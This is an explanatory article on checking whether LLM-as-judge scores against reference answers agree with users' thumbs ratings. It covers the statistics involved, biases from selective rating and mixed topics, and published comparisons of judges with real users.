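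AUC is calculated as before, except that one answer can now outscore another by one grade or two. It is 0.66, slightly higher than the 0.625 from the yes/no verdict, because the judge now also separates full matches from partial ones. Ties are common when a score has few grades, so the software must count each tie as half. Many statistics packages offer this calculation as Mann–Whitney U, and *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics* explains that the two methods give equivalent estimates.

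The factor √(p × (1 − p)) makes the point-biserial correlation depend on the share of thumbs-up. To see how much, suppose the scores vary equally within each group, and the gap between the two averages is d times the standard deviation within a group. Then

r = d × √(p × (1 − p)) / √(1 + d² × p × (1 − p))

If the mean scores of thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers differ by half a standard deviation (d = 0.5), r is 0.21 when 75% of ratings are positive and 0.11 when 95% are. AUC is 0.64 in both cases if the scores in each group follow a bell curve. A team that sees its correlation drop from 0.21 to 0.11 might therefore blame the judge when the only change is that a smaller share of ratings are thumbs-down.

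Targets from expert validations are therefore unrealistic for thumbs ratings. *Judge's Verdict* required a correlation of 0.80 with human graders. If 75% of thumbs ratings are positive, reaching 0.80 would require a gap of about 3.1 standard deviations between the average scores of thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers. That corresponds to an AUC above 0.98, which is almost perfect separation.

### When logistic regression is better

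A correlation doesn't tell a team how many more users will be unhappy if scores fall. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes/no outcome, comes closer. It estimates how the odds of a thumbs-up change with the score:

log(odds of thumbs-up) = a + b × grade

The odds of a thumbs-up in the table above are 75 to 50, 75 to 25 and 150 to 25, or 1.5, 3 and 6. They double with each grade, so b is log 2, or 0.69, when the grades are counted as 0, 1 and 2. If 100 rated answers drop from a full to a partial match, the model predicts about 11 more thumbs-down. This prediction applies only to answers that users rate, and it assumes that the drop itself changes how users react, which the correlation alone can't establish.

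The method is especially useful when something else affects both the score and the rating. In the earlier example, refund answers got 90% thumbs-up and printer answers 70%. If refund answers also match their references more often, part of the overall link between scores and ratings comes from the topic. Adding topic to the regression shows whether higher-scoring answers still get better ratings among questions on the same topic. The team can add answer length or assistant version in the same way, and an extended model can account for users who rate several answers.

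The odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change, also stays the same when only the share of thumbs-up changes. For the yes/no verdict, it is (225/50) / (75/50) = 3 in all three columns of the earlier table. Its size depends on the units, so the graded judge has an odds ratio of 2 per grade but 4 if the team rescales the grades to run from 0 to 1. The model also assumes that each step between grades multiplies the odds by the same amount. If users barely notice a missing detail but hate a contradiction, the team should estimate the effect of each grade separately.

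Logistic regression adds little if the team only wants to know how well a single score separates the two groups. As long as higher scores go with more thumbs-up, the regression's predictions rank the answers in the same order as the scores, so the AUC is still 0.66.

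## What can distort the correlation?

In the help desk's 400 ratings, the association between matching the reference and getting a thumbs-up had a phi of 0.23 and an odds ratio of 3. Such figures can be far from the truth even if the judge grades every answer correctly, because they also depend on which users clicked, how many did, and what they had asked.

### Selective rating

Across all 10,000 help-desk answers, the odds that the user is satisfied are 6 to 1 when the answer matches the reference and 2 to 1 when it does not, so the true odds ratio is 3. The table shows what the team would see under three rating patterns. In each, satisfied users rate 1% of their answers and dissatisfied users rate more.

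| Who rates | Up, match | Up, no match | Down, match | Down, no match | Odds ratio | AUC | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 6,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.625 | 70% |
| Dissatisfied users rate 10% of all answers | 60 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 0.625 | 57% |
| They rate 5% of matching and 15% of non-matching answers | 60 | 20 | 50 | 150 | 9 | 0.75 | 75% |
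| They rate 15% of matching and 5% of non-matching answers | 60 | 20 | 150 | 50 | 1 | 0.50 | 39% |

In the second row, dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to click, but the odds ratio is still (60 × 100) / (20 × 100) = 3. The 1% rate scales both thumbs-up counts by the same factor and the 10% rate scales both thumbs-down counts by the same factor, so the factors cancel. AUC also stays the same, as it does whenever only the share of thumbs-up changes. Agreement falls because most ratings now come from dissatisfied users, and the judge gives a "no match" label to only half of the answers they rated.

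In the third row, a dissatisfied user is three times as likely to click if the answer did not match. The factors no longer cancel, and the odds ratio triples to 9. If the pattern is reversed, as in the last row, the link disappears. All three patterns produce 80 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, so the team can't tell from the totals which one it has.

Both harmful patterns are plausible. Someone who follows the wrong steps and loses an hour may be angrier than someone who is correctly told that the warranty has expired, which would inflate the correlation. But a customer might also click thumbs-down in protest at an accurate refusal and leave without rating a vague answer, which would weaken it.

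Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010) show in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* that, in general, selective sampling leaves the odds ratio unchanged if, among people with the same outcome, the chance of entering the sample does not depend on the other variable. Medical researchers rely on this in case-control studies, where they deliberately recruit far more sick people than a random sample would contain. People who click thumbs buttons are volunteers, and Didelez and colleagues warn that studies of volunteers may also select on the outcome.

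A simple formula gives the size of the error. With κ again as the click rate of dissatisfied users divided by that of satisfied users,

observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (κ for non-matching answers / κ for matching answers)

In the third row, κ is 15 for non-matching answers and 5 for matching ones, so the result is off by a factor of 3, and the team divides by that factor to correct it. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* (Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula.

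As with average ratings, the team can't work out κ from the clicks. Even Morandi and Viswanathan's model, which lets κ vary by topic, assumes that, given the topic and the user's satisfaction, nothing else about an answer affects who clicks. Chung and Lin (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias*, also conclude that nobody can correct this bias without information about the users who didn't click, so the best remedy is again to survey some of them.

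If that is impossible, the team can test how much its result depends on the assumption. If the observed odds ratio is 3, the true value is 1.5 when κ is twice as large for non-matching answers, 1 (no link) when it is three times as large, and 6 when it is half as large. Bokern and colleagues ran a similar test when they compared deaths among users of two types of inhaler in 240 hospital patients with COVID-19, because some severely ill people never reached hospital. The observed odds ratio was 1.07, and the corrected values ranged from 0.81 to 1.28 across four scenarios, none of which showed a clear difference between the inhalers.

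Selection doesn't always distort an association much. Chung and Lin used a Taiwanese health survey of 15,247 people, 88% of whom agreed to let researchers link their records. The odds ratio between smoking and having a bowel examination was 0.76 among those who agreed and 0.69 among everyone. But when only 3% of answers get a rating, κ can vary far more.

### Mixed topics

Suppose 200 of the rated answers are to easy questions and 200 tell customers they can't have a refund. The answers to easy questions usually match the reference, and users usually like them. The refusals match half the time, because the refund rules are complicated, and users like them less.

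| Topic | Up, match | Up, no match | Down, match | Down, no match | Phi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy questions | 162 | 18 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Refund refusals | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Both together | 222 | 78 | 58 | 42 | 0.15 |

Answers to easy questions get a thumbs-up 90% of the time and refusals 60% of the time, whether or not they match the reference, so the score and the ratings are not linked within either group. But in the pooled data, matching answers get a thumbs-up 79% of the time and the others 65%, because most of the matching answers are to easy questions.

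The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) calls this Yule's association paradox, after the statistician George Udny Yule, who discussed such cases in 1903. For example, people who sleep in their clothes often wake up with a headache, because drinking leads to both. The better-known Simpson's paradox can also hide a real link. In Edward Simpson's 1951 example, a treatment raised the recovery rate by about four percentage points among men and among women, yet treated and untreated patients had the same recovery rate overall. Either problem can arise only if the grouping variable, here the topic, is related to both the score and the rating.

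Mixing answers to different prompts can make the correlation higher than it is among answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the scores with stored quality labels. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the labels. Using the judge's scores to choose among the four answers gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. The labels were not thumbs ratings, but users' questions also vary in difficulty, so the same effect could occur with thumbs ratings.

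Which correlation to use depends on what the team wants to know. The pooled correlation is suitable for predicting which live answers will get a thumbs-down, because differences between topics help with that prediction. If the team wants to know whether users would prefer an answer to the same question that is closer to the reference, it needs the correlation within topics. It can calculate this separately for each topic and average the results, or add topic to a logistic regression. The topics must be narrow enough, since "refunds" may itself combine easy questions with refusals.

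Odds ratios can change when a team adds topic to the regression, even if mixing topics has not distorted anything. Suppose half of the answers in each of two topics match. In the first topic, 90% of matching and 75% of non-matching answers get a thumbs-up. In the second, the shares are 50% and 25%. The odds ratio is 3 in both topics. If the topics are the same size, the pooled shares are 70% and 50%, which give an odds ratio of 2.3. The gap between the shares doesn't have this problem. It is 15 points in the first topic, 25 in the second and 20 in the pooled data, which is the average of the two. To check for distortion from mixing, it is therefore better to compare these gaps than the odds ratios.

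### Noise in the scores and ratings

A user in a hurry may hit the wrong button, and a judge may give the same answer 0.5 on one run and 1 on the next. Random errors like these make a correlation look weaker than it is. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, set out a way to correct for them in a 1904 paper that Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, calls a masterpiece. The key quantity is reliability, the share of the variation in a measurement that is not random error. It runs from 0 to 1, and

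observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of ratings)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.8 for the scores and 0.5 for the ratings, the team would see a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.32. The observed value is lower because a correlation divides how much two measurements vary together by how much each varies on its own. Independent errors cancel out of the first quantity on average but add to the second, as the derivation in *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes* shows. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, as Yule noted in his textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of 0.32.

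The formula is only approximate for yes/no ratings, but the effect is similar. If one in ten of the help desk's users had clicked the wrong button, phi would have dropped from 0.23 to about 0.18.

There is little direct evidence about the reliability of thumbs ratings, because users normally rate an answer once. The example's reliability of 0.5 is close to the 0.49 to 0.55 that *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports for single human ratings of model answers. At 0.5, even a perfect score could not correlate with the ratings above √0.5 = 0.71. The limit can be far lower. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. When the researchers randomly split the raters into two groups, the groups' averages correlated at only 0.049. This implies a reliability of 0.093 for the full averages and a maximum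 correlation of about 0.30. The paper cautions that this limit depends on the assumptions behind the formula and that the reliability estimate is uncertain.

Noise also complicates comparisons between criteria. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges correlated more strongly with people on the criteria where people agreed more with each other, such as completeness and helpfulness, and concludes that people and models find the same criteria difficult. That may be right, but noisier human ratings on the other criteria would lower the correlation there even if the judges were equally good at every criterion.

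A team can reverse Spearman's formula by dividing the observed correlation by its square-root term. In the example, 0.32 / 0.63 gives back 0.5. In practice, the corrected value is often unstable. The psychology paper *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated realistic data with a true correlation of 0.80, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Schumacker notes in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that the correction doesn't improve a measure's predictive power, so a score that has a correlation of 0.32 with thumbs ratings predicts them no better after the correction.

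The formula also assumes that the judge's errors and the users' errors are unrelated. If both favor needlessly long answers, their shared error makes the correlation too high instead of too low. Repeated errors can also make the judge look more reliable than it is. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), scores from different judges correlated at 0.78 to 0.90, but this would support the 0.8 in the example only if the judges shared few errors.

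### A narrow range of scores

An assistant can get better and make its judge look worse. If nearly every answer now scores between 0.8 and 1, the scores have less variation with which to predict ratings, while everything else that affects users varies as much as before. Let u be the new standard deviation of the scores divided by the old one. If the scores and the outcome follow a straight line with even scatter around it, a correlation of r becomes

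new correlation = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Halving the spread turns a correlation of 0.5 into 0.25 / √(0.75 + 0.0625) = 0.28.

Universities have long faced this problem, because they know the later grades only of the applicants they admitted. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (2017) quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks those who passed. A help desk has the same problem if it blocks low-scoring answers before users see them. If it had shown users only the full and partial matches from the earlier table of graded scores, the correlation would have fallen from 0.25 to 0.13 and the AUC from 0.66 to 0.58. The odds of a thumbs-up would still have doubled with each grade, because the filter selects on the score alone.

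The range of scores can also be too wide. If experts write references only for the best and worst answers, and this doubles the spread, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.76. That would exaggerate how well the judge performs on ordinary answers.

A logistic regression is therefore a good remedy when the filter used only the score. The other option is to apply the formula in reverse, using the spread of scores in the full population. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out that this needs accurate figures for both the full population and the filtered group, and that few of the original studies of job performance reported them. A support team can get these figures more easily than an employer, because it can also have the judge score unrated answers that have references. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (2016) notes that researchers had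 widely studied the standard corrections for continuous outcomes but not for yes/no ones, so a team should treat a corrected correlation with thumbs ratings as approximate.

### How precise is the estimate?

A phi of 0.23 from 400 ratings has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.32. The usual calculation, devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, has three steps:

1. Convert the correlation to z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which gives 0.24.
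2. Add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), which is 0.10 for 400 ratings.
3. Convert both ends back to correlations.

The method assumes normally distributed data, so it is only approximate for yes/no labels. The odds ratio of 3 has an interval of 1.9 to 4.8, and the AUC of 0.625 has an interval of 0.57 to 0.68. Among the rated answers, the data show a link between the judge's scores and users' thumbs ratings, but they don't establish whether it is weak or moderate.

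Most of this uncertainty comes from the 100 thumbs-down. The margin of error for AUC is 0.055. Another 300 thumbs-up would reduce it only to 0.052, but another 100 thumbs-down would reduce it to 0.042. A team whose users mostly click thumbs-up should therefore write references for as many thumbs-down answers as it can before adding more thumbs-up ones.

These intervals assume that every rating is independent. If 100 users left four ratings each, some would be generous every time and others harsh. The intra-user correlation measures how alike one user's ratings are. With m ratings per user and an intra-user correlation of ρ,

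effective number of ratings = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the 400 ratings estimate an average, such as the share of thumbs-up, about as precisely as 400 / 1.9, or about 210, independent ratings would. For the correlation between scores and ratings, this loss of precision is closer to a worst case, in which scores also barely vary among each user's answers. The interval for phi would then widen to about 0.10 to 0.36. If scores vary as much among one user's answers as across all answers, repeated ratings reduce precision much less.

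By the same arithmetic, a panel of judges removes less noise than a team might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges tended to make the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.394 between their errors. The panel was therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.394) = 2.17 independent judges. Changing the wording or the temperature, which sets how random a model's output is, made almost no difference.

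To allow for repeated ratings, a team can use a cluster bootstrap. It draws users at random, with replacement, keeps all of each chosen user's ratings together, and recalculates the correlation. It does this perhaps 1,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Landesberg resampled prompts instead of users, because the four answers to a prompt were not independent. Resampling by question is also the right choice for a help desk if many of its ratings concern a few common questions.

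### Trying many judge prompts

Teams rarely test just one judge prompt. By convention, a result is "significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If a team tries 20 prompts whose scores have no link with ratings, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Choosing the judge prompt that correlates best with the thumbs ratings inflates the reported correlation. With 400 ratings, the best of 20 useless and unrelated prompts would have a phi of about 0.09 on average. With real prompts, the figure will usually be lower, because they all grade the same answers and their scores resemble each other. Trying different scales, pass marks and date ranges also counts as making extra attempts, even if the team never reports them.

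One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of prompts tried. With 20 prompts, each would need a result that chance produces less than 0.25% of the time. On 400 ratings, that means a phi of about 0.15 instead of 0.10. Alternatively, the team can choose a prompt using 200 of the ratings and test only that prompt on the other 200, where it would need a phi of about 0.14. The second half also gives an estimate of phi that the search for the best prompt has not inflated. All ratings from one user should go into the same half.

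## What happened when judges were compared with real users?

No published study appears to have scored answers against human-written references and then compared those scores with thumbs ratings of the same answers. At DNV, Bach and colleagues had human replies to use as references but no customer ratings. Türkmen and Keleş had about 150,000 thumbs ratings at Trendyol but no references.

Three other papers compare judges with real users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant for researchers. *When LLM-as-Judge Metrics and User Preferences Diverge* (Pasquali, 2025) describes a question-answering system that users liked much more than the judge's scores suggested. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examines complaints that users typed during chats.

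| Study | Did the judge see a reference? | What users gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Türkmen and Keleş | No, but it saw past answers about similar products | Thumbs ratings |
| Balepur and colleagues | No, but it saw the user's chosen research papers | Satisfied or not satisfied, during interviews |
| Pasquali | Yes, answers that experts had approved | Preferences in A/B tests |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | No | Written complaints |

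### Shopping questions at Trendyol

Each Trendyol judge received the shopper's question, the past questions and answers the assistant had retrieved, the assistant's instructions and its final answer. It labeled the answer satisfactory or gave one of the same four reasons for dissatisfaction that shoppers could pick. Türkmen and Keleş tried several sets of example gradings in the prompt and kept the ten examples that gave the best agreement on a separate sample, so the prompt was partly tuned to match shoppers' ratings.

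Shoppers were satisfied with 77.2% of the answers they rated. The last two columns of the table are calculated from that figure and the published rates.

| Judge | Answers it approved | Agreement with shoppers | Kappa | Disliked answers it flagged | Liked answers it flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.5% | 0.15 | 49% | 31% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 72.5% | 0.23 | 42% | 18% |
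| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6% | 73.5% | 0.20 | 34% | 15% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 78.7% | 75.0% | 0.27 | 42% | 15% |

A judge that approved every answer would have agreed with shoppers 77.2% of the time, more often than any of the four judges did. All four kappas are above 0, though, so the judges agreed with shoppers more than would be expected by chance. Of the answers that Claude flagged, about 45% had a thumbs-down, compared with 23% of all rated answers. A team could use Claude to decide which answers to read first, but if it read only the flagged ones, it would miss more than half of the answers that shoppers disliked. Claude's AUC works out to 0.63, almost the same as in the invented help-desk example.

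Türkmen and Keleş suggest that o4-mini did better than GPT-4o because it is a reasoning model. The advantage looks smaller when measured by AUC, which was 0.62 for o4-mini and 0.59 for GPT-4o. Much of GPT-4o's low agreement comes from its strictness, since it flagged 35% of answers while shoppers disliked only 23%. The published margins of error suggest that Gemini and Claude graded only about 10,000 answers each, which is still enough to measure agreement to within a percentage point. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so a current model might do better.

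The judges also gave different reasons from the shoppers:

| Reason | Shoppers | GPT-4o | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insufficient or incomplete | 62.3% | 37.4% | 45.1% | 45.7% | 59.1% |
| Misleading or incorrect | 14.2% | 62.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 39.2% |
| Unclear | 15.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Irrelevant | 7.8% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

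Each column covers only the answers that rater rejected, so the columns describe different but partly overlapping sets. Even so, shoppers chose "unclear" far more often than the judges did. They chose it for about one in six of the answers they disliked, while each judge chose it for fewer than one in a hundred. Perhaps a language model can interpret a clumsy sentence so easily that it fails to flag one a shopper might struggle with.

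Türkmen and Keleş think the judges chose "misleading" so often because they could see the retrieved answers and shoppers could not. That is probably part of the reason, but the prompt matters too. It required the judge to penalise anything the retrieved answers didn't support. If those answers were no help, the only correct reply was "I am sorry, I do not know", which few shoppers would find satisfying. The judge likewise had to reward a refusal of requests such as "send red color".

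The results for such requests fit this explanation for two of the judges. Claude approved 87.9% of the replies and Gemini 87.6%, but shoppers liked only 73.7%. On factual questions, Claude approved 77.1% and shoppers liked 77.5%. GPT-4o and o4-mini didn't show the same pattern. At least some of the disagreement seems to arise because the judges were asked whether the assistant had followed the company's rules, while the shoppers' ratings reflected whether they were happy.

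### Weak evidence and different sellers

For roughly one answer in eight, the assistant had found only weakly related material. On these answers, the judges agreed with shoppers 50% to 58% of the time, with kappas of 0.06 to 0.16. A judge that approved every answer would have agreed with shoppers 61% of the time. Shoppers' satisfaction fell from 79.6% with good material to 61.1% with weak material, but the judges' approval fell much further. Claude's approval rate, for example, fell from 83.0% to 44.0%.

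The judge could more easily detect that an answer lacked support than the shopper could, but it had no reference for checking whether the answer was true anyway. The seller would often have known the right answer, and a reference from the seller would have let the judge identify which unsupported answers were true.

Questions about sellers caused a different problem because several shops may sell the same product on Trendyol, and the right answer about delivery or packaging depends on which shop the customer means. A past answer from another shop can look like good evidence but be wrong, so references would help only if each one came from the right seller. On these questions, Claude's kappa fell to 0.17, although GPT-4o's rose slightly to 0.19.

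Shoppers liked 80.3% of short answers and 66.6% of long ones, even though their main complaint was missing information. The most likely explanation is that harder questions get longer answers. GPT-4o approved about 65% of answers, whether short or long, so its ratings didn't reflect whatever made the long answers less satisfying.

Türkmen and Keleş recommend letting several judges vote and combining the result with user feedback. They did not test voting, which would probably help only a little because judges tend to make the same mistakes.

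### A research assistant and its users

Balepur and colleagues studied MyScholarQA, an assistant that writes reports from scientific papers. It reads papers the user has chosen and writes a profile of the user's interests. It then proposes ways to tailor the report, such as focusing on certain methods. The user picks which proposals to use, and MyScholarQA writes the report.

The assistant did well in tests with simulated users and language-model judges. The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists, who brought their own papers and questions. These users were satisfied with 73% of the 1,044 items they judged, which included statements in their profiles, proposals for tailoring the report, and how the report carried them out. Their complaints revealed nine common problems that the earlier tests had missed. Some proposals were so specific that the report would have left out useful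 material. Some profiles described a habit of the whole field, such as listing a paper's contributions, as a trait of the user.

Balepur and colleagues tested whether judges could predict these complaints. For each item that a user disliked, they added two that the same user had liked, one of them chosen for its similar style. Four judges saw the papers and other context that the user had seen, along with six examples and a definition of the problem. None did significantly better than guessing that the user liked everything, which is right two thirds of the time. Giving the judges fewer examples or simply asking them whether the user would be satisfied didn't help.

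The judges' verdicts may still have contained some information despite this result. The Trendyol judges were also less accurate than a guess that everyone was happy, yet their verdicts were somewhat informative. Accuracy alone can't show whether the same was true here. The researchers also tested each problem separately and corrected for the number of tests, which makes a modest ability hard to detect, and they deliberately chose difficult comparisons. The experiment does show that a judge with an ordinary prompt could not have replaced the interviews.

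Users could tell better than the judges whether a profile described them, but they were less reliable about the reports. MyScholarQA highlights the passages that carry out each of the user's requests. When it highlighted nothing, some users assumed that no relevant material existed, but the system had made an error. A judge with a reference listing the relevant papers could have caught the error.

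### Differences between users

Two people can rate the same answer differently, so a judge that sees only the question and answer can't match both of them. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to know the user. They used 6,474 chatbot replies that 90 people had rated from 1 to 5 while planning trips, meals, gifts or courses of study. None of the judges saw reference answers. Scores from general-purpose judges had correlations of 0.13 to 0.21 with the users' ratings, while scores from a judge that also had a summary of the user's past conversations and ratings had a correlation of 0.36.

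Most of that improvement may come from knowing how generous each user is. A much simpler method, reusing the user's scores from similar past conversations, reached 0.33. The summary also included the user's average score, and Wang and colleagues adjusted the judge's scores to fit each user's normal range. A help desk seldom has this rating history because many customers rate only one answer, so some mismatch between the judge's scores and customers' ratings will remain, however good the judge is.

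A team can also use the ratings of its users as a group to develop a judge's criteria. Ryan and colleagues compared judges' scores with users' thumbs ratings on 100 product descriptions, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Two plain judges without references reached 0.16 and 0.27. With criteria derived partly from the ratings, the same two models reached 0.33 and 0.38. The plain judges' results had an uncertainty of about ±0.14, so the size of the gain is unclear.

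*A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) reports a similar gain for a tool that reviews code. Its test set had 100 reviews rated thumbs-up and 100 rated thumbs-down, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Llama 3.1 70B reached 56% without special training, and a judge trained on developers' feedback reached 62%. With 200 reviews, the margin of error is about 7 points, so only the trained judge was clearly better than guessing.

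### Close answers that users like or dislike

The help desk's 400 rated answers fall into four groups, depending on whether they matched the reference and whether users liked them. A correlation combines all four groups into one number. To interpret that number, the team has to read some answers from each group and ask whether the judge or the user could better assess each one.

Answers that are close to the reference and that users like are usually good. But when the reference is outdated, an answer that repeats it can score well with the judge and also please a customer who doesn't know the policy has changed. The team needs to have someone who knows the current policy check a few of these answers, even though nothing about them looks suspicious.

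A user may dislike an answer that is close to the reference because it correctly gives bad news, such as that a warranty has expired. The judge's high score and the user's low rating may then both be right. The user may also have expected more from the assistant, or the reference may leave out the next step. The judge's score is a better guide to whether the answer matches the policy, while the user's rating is a better guide to whether it solved the problem.

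Sometimes a user's question is incomplete. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only later says that it should be vegan. An ordinary recipe could match the reference perfectly and still disappoint this user. A judge that scored it highly wouldn't be wrong, because the user hadn't yet mentioned the requirement. When the researchers collected complaints from real chats, a language model classified more than half of them as too personal to apply to everyone who asked the same question.

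They used the remaining complaints to test whether judges recognise a real improvement. A model revised each criticised answer twice, once with the user's complaint and once without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions and chose the one it considered better or declared a tie. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it in 34% of 215 cases with a strong model making the revisions, and in 54% of 274 cases with a weaker one.

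These figures probably exaggerate how often the judge was wrong. The researchers again used a language model to decide which revisions had fixed the problem, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human annotator's, with a kappa of 0.24 on 63 examples. Some of the fixes that the judge missed may therefore not have been fixes. Ties also counted against the judge, although it may have rated both revisions favorably.

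In a second experiment, which had more reliable labels (a kappa of 0.81), the researchers had a model insert errors into good answers. One error changed a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. When only one fix succeeded, the judge preferred it in 55% of cases for the strong model and 81% for the weaker one. The judge still missed many real fixes, and a further analysis suggests that changes in style often skewed its choices.

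The judges in these comparisons had no reference, and one would probably have helped. When Gemini compared the damaged answers with the undamaged originals, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. The task was easy because the two texts were almost identical apart from the error, but the result suggests that a judge can spot a serious mistake when it has a correct version to compare against. A reference won't help with a complaint about something the reference doesn't mention. In those cases the user is better able to tell whether the answer was wrong, because they may have run the code or followed the instructions.

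### Distant answers that users like

An answer can differ from the reference because it is better. Pasquali measured a correctness score of only 55% for a system that users preferred more than 70% of the time. He found that the judge, which used a method based on Ragas, was counting additional facts as errors, the same flaw that put the shoe shop's full answer last. He switched to categories much like Promptfoo's, which separate extra information from contradictions, and the correctness score rose to 78%.

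The explanation is convincing, but the numbers are weaker evidence. The account gives no sample sizes and doesn't identify the alternative that users compared with the system. The new score also isn't more believable just because 78% is closer to 70%, since a preference rate and a correctness score need not be similar. A system that is right 55% of the time can win most comparisons if its rival is worse.

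Users could judge whether they liked the additional information, but not necessarily whether it was true. The new categories don't establish that either, because a made-up fact can be consistent with the expert's answer.

A reference can also answer a different question from the one the user had in mind. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) studied 5,103 comparisons in which people asked two AI search systems a question and voted on the answers. GPT-4.1 used the two answers and web pages the systems had cited to list the facts a good answer should contain, then checked how many of them each answer gave. This resembles scoring against a reference, although a model wrote the lists and users voted instead of giving thumbs ratings.

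When users chose a winner, that answer also had the higher fact score about 54% of the time. In the other cases, the losing answer scored higher or the two scores were too close to call. The losing answer scored higher more often for ambiguous questions (19%) than for questions that required a lot of knowledge (15%). One user typed only "Potatoes", so only they could know what kind of answer they wanted. An answer about history and nutrition had the higher fact score, but the user preferred the one about varieties and cooking methods.

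Human experts have the same difficulty. *Search Arena* (2025), which describes the source of these votes, reports that three experts judged 100 comparisons. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the original users 68% of the time, when random choice would give 50%. Even a language-model judge as good as an expert would often disagree with users on questions like these.

At other times, users like an answer that is far from the reference because they don't know that it failed. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had AI agents handle shop and airline requests from simulated customers. Objective checks, mostly of the agent's changes to the company's database, showed whether it had completed the task. Three people read 150 of the conversations and rated how satisfying they were. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying and 57.3% of the whole sample, so their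 ratings did not indicate whether the task had succeeded.

The three raters were not customers and had nothing to lose if a booking went wrong. A real customer would eventually notice the mistake, though perhaps only after clicking thumbs-up. Similarly, when people rated conversations with an AI maths tutor, 38.7% of those they gave at least 8 out of 10 were incorrect.

Judges can make the same mistake. On the larger set of shop and airline conversations, Claude Opus 4.8 saw only the dialogue and rated how satisfying it felt, and those ratings predicted success with an AUC of 0.49. The AUC was 0.73 when the judge also saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions and was told to consider whether the agent had solved the problem. The judge was better placed than the raters only when it had evidence they lacked. For a help desk, a correct and current reference provides such evidence. If the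 assistant promises a refund within two days but the reference lists five, the team should trust the judge's score over a happy customer's rating.

### Distant answers that users dislike

When an answer gets both a low score from the judge and a thumbs-down from the user, the two ratings may have different causes. Suppose the shoe shop's assistant gives the wrong refund date and doesn't mention the returns label. The judge may give a low score because of the date, while the customer clicks thumbs-down because the parcel can't be sent without a label. If the team corrects only the date, the score will rise, but the answer will still annoy customers because it leaves out the label.

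A judge and a customer can reject the same answer for different reasons. The judge may find a wrong date by checking the reference, while the customer knows which missing detail made the answer useless. The Trendyol results suggest that this happens often, since shoppers mainly complained about missing information and most of the judges mainly flagged errors. But Türkmen and Keleş published the reasons only as separate totals for judges and shoppers, so it isn't clear how often the two disagreed about why the same answer was bad. A team can find out by asking both to choose reasons from the same list and comparing their choices for each answer.

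## Does a higher score after a model change mean happier users?

Suppose an update to the help desk's assistant raises the share of answers that match the reference from 70% to 80%. Before the update, 86% of users who got a matching answer were satisfied, compared with 67% of those who didn't. If those rates still hold, overall satisfaction should rise from 80% to 82%. But the update also makes the assistant curt, which annoys users whether or not the answer matches.

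| | Before | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that match | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Users satisfied with matching answers | 86% | 86% | 80% |
| Users satisfied with other answers | 67% | 67% | 60% |
| All users satisfied | 80% | 82% | 76% |

The extra matches add about two points to satisfaction, but the curt style takes away about six, so satisfaction falls by four. Even if every answer had matched after the update, satisfaction would only have returned to 80%.

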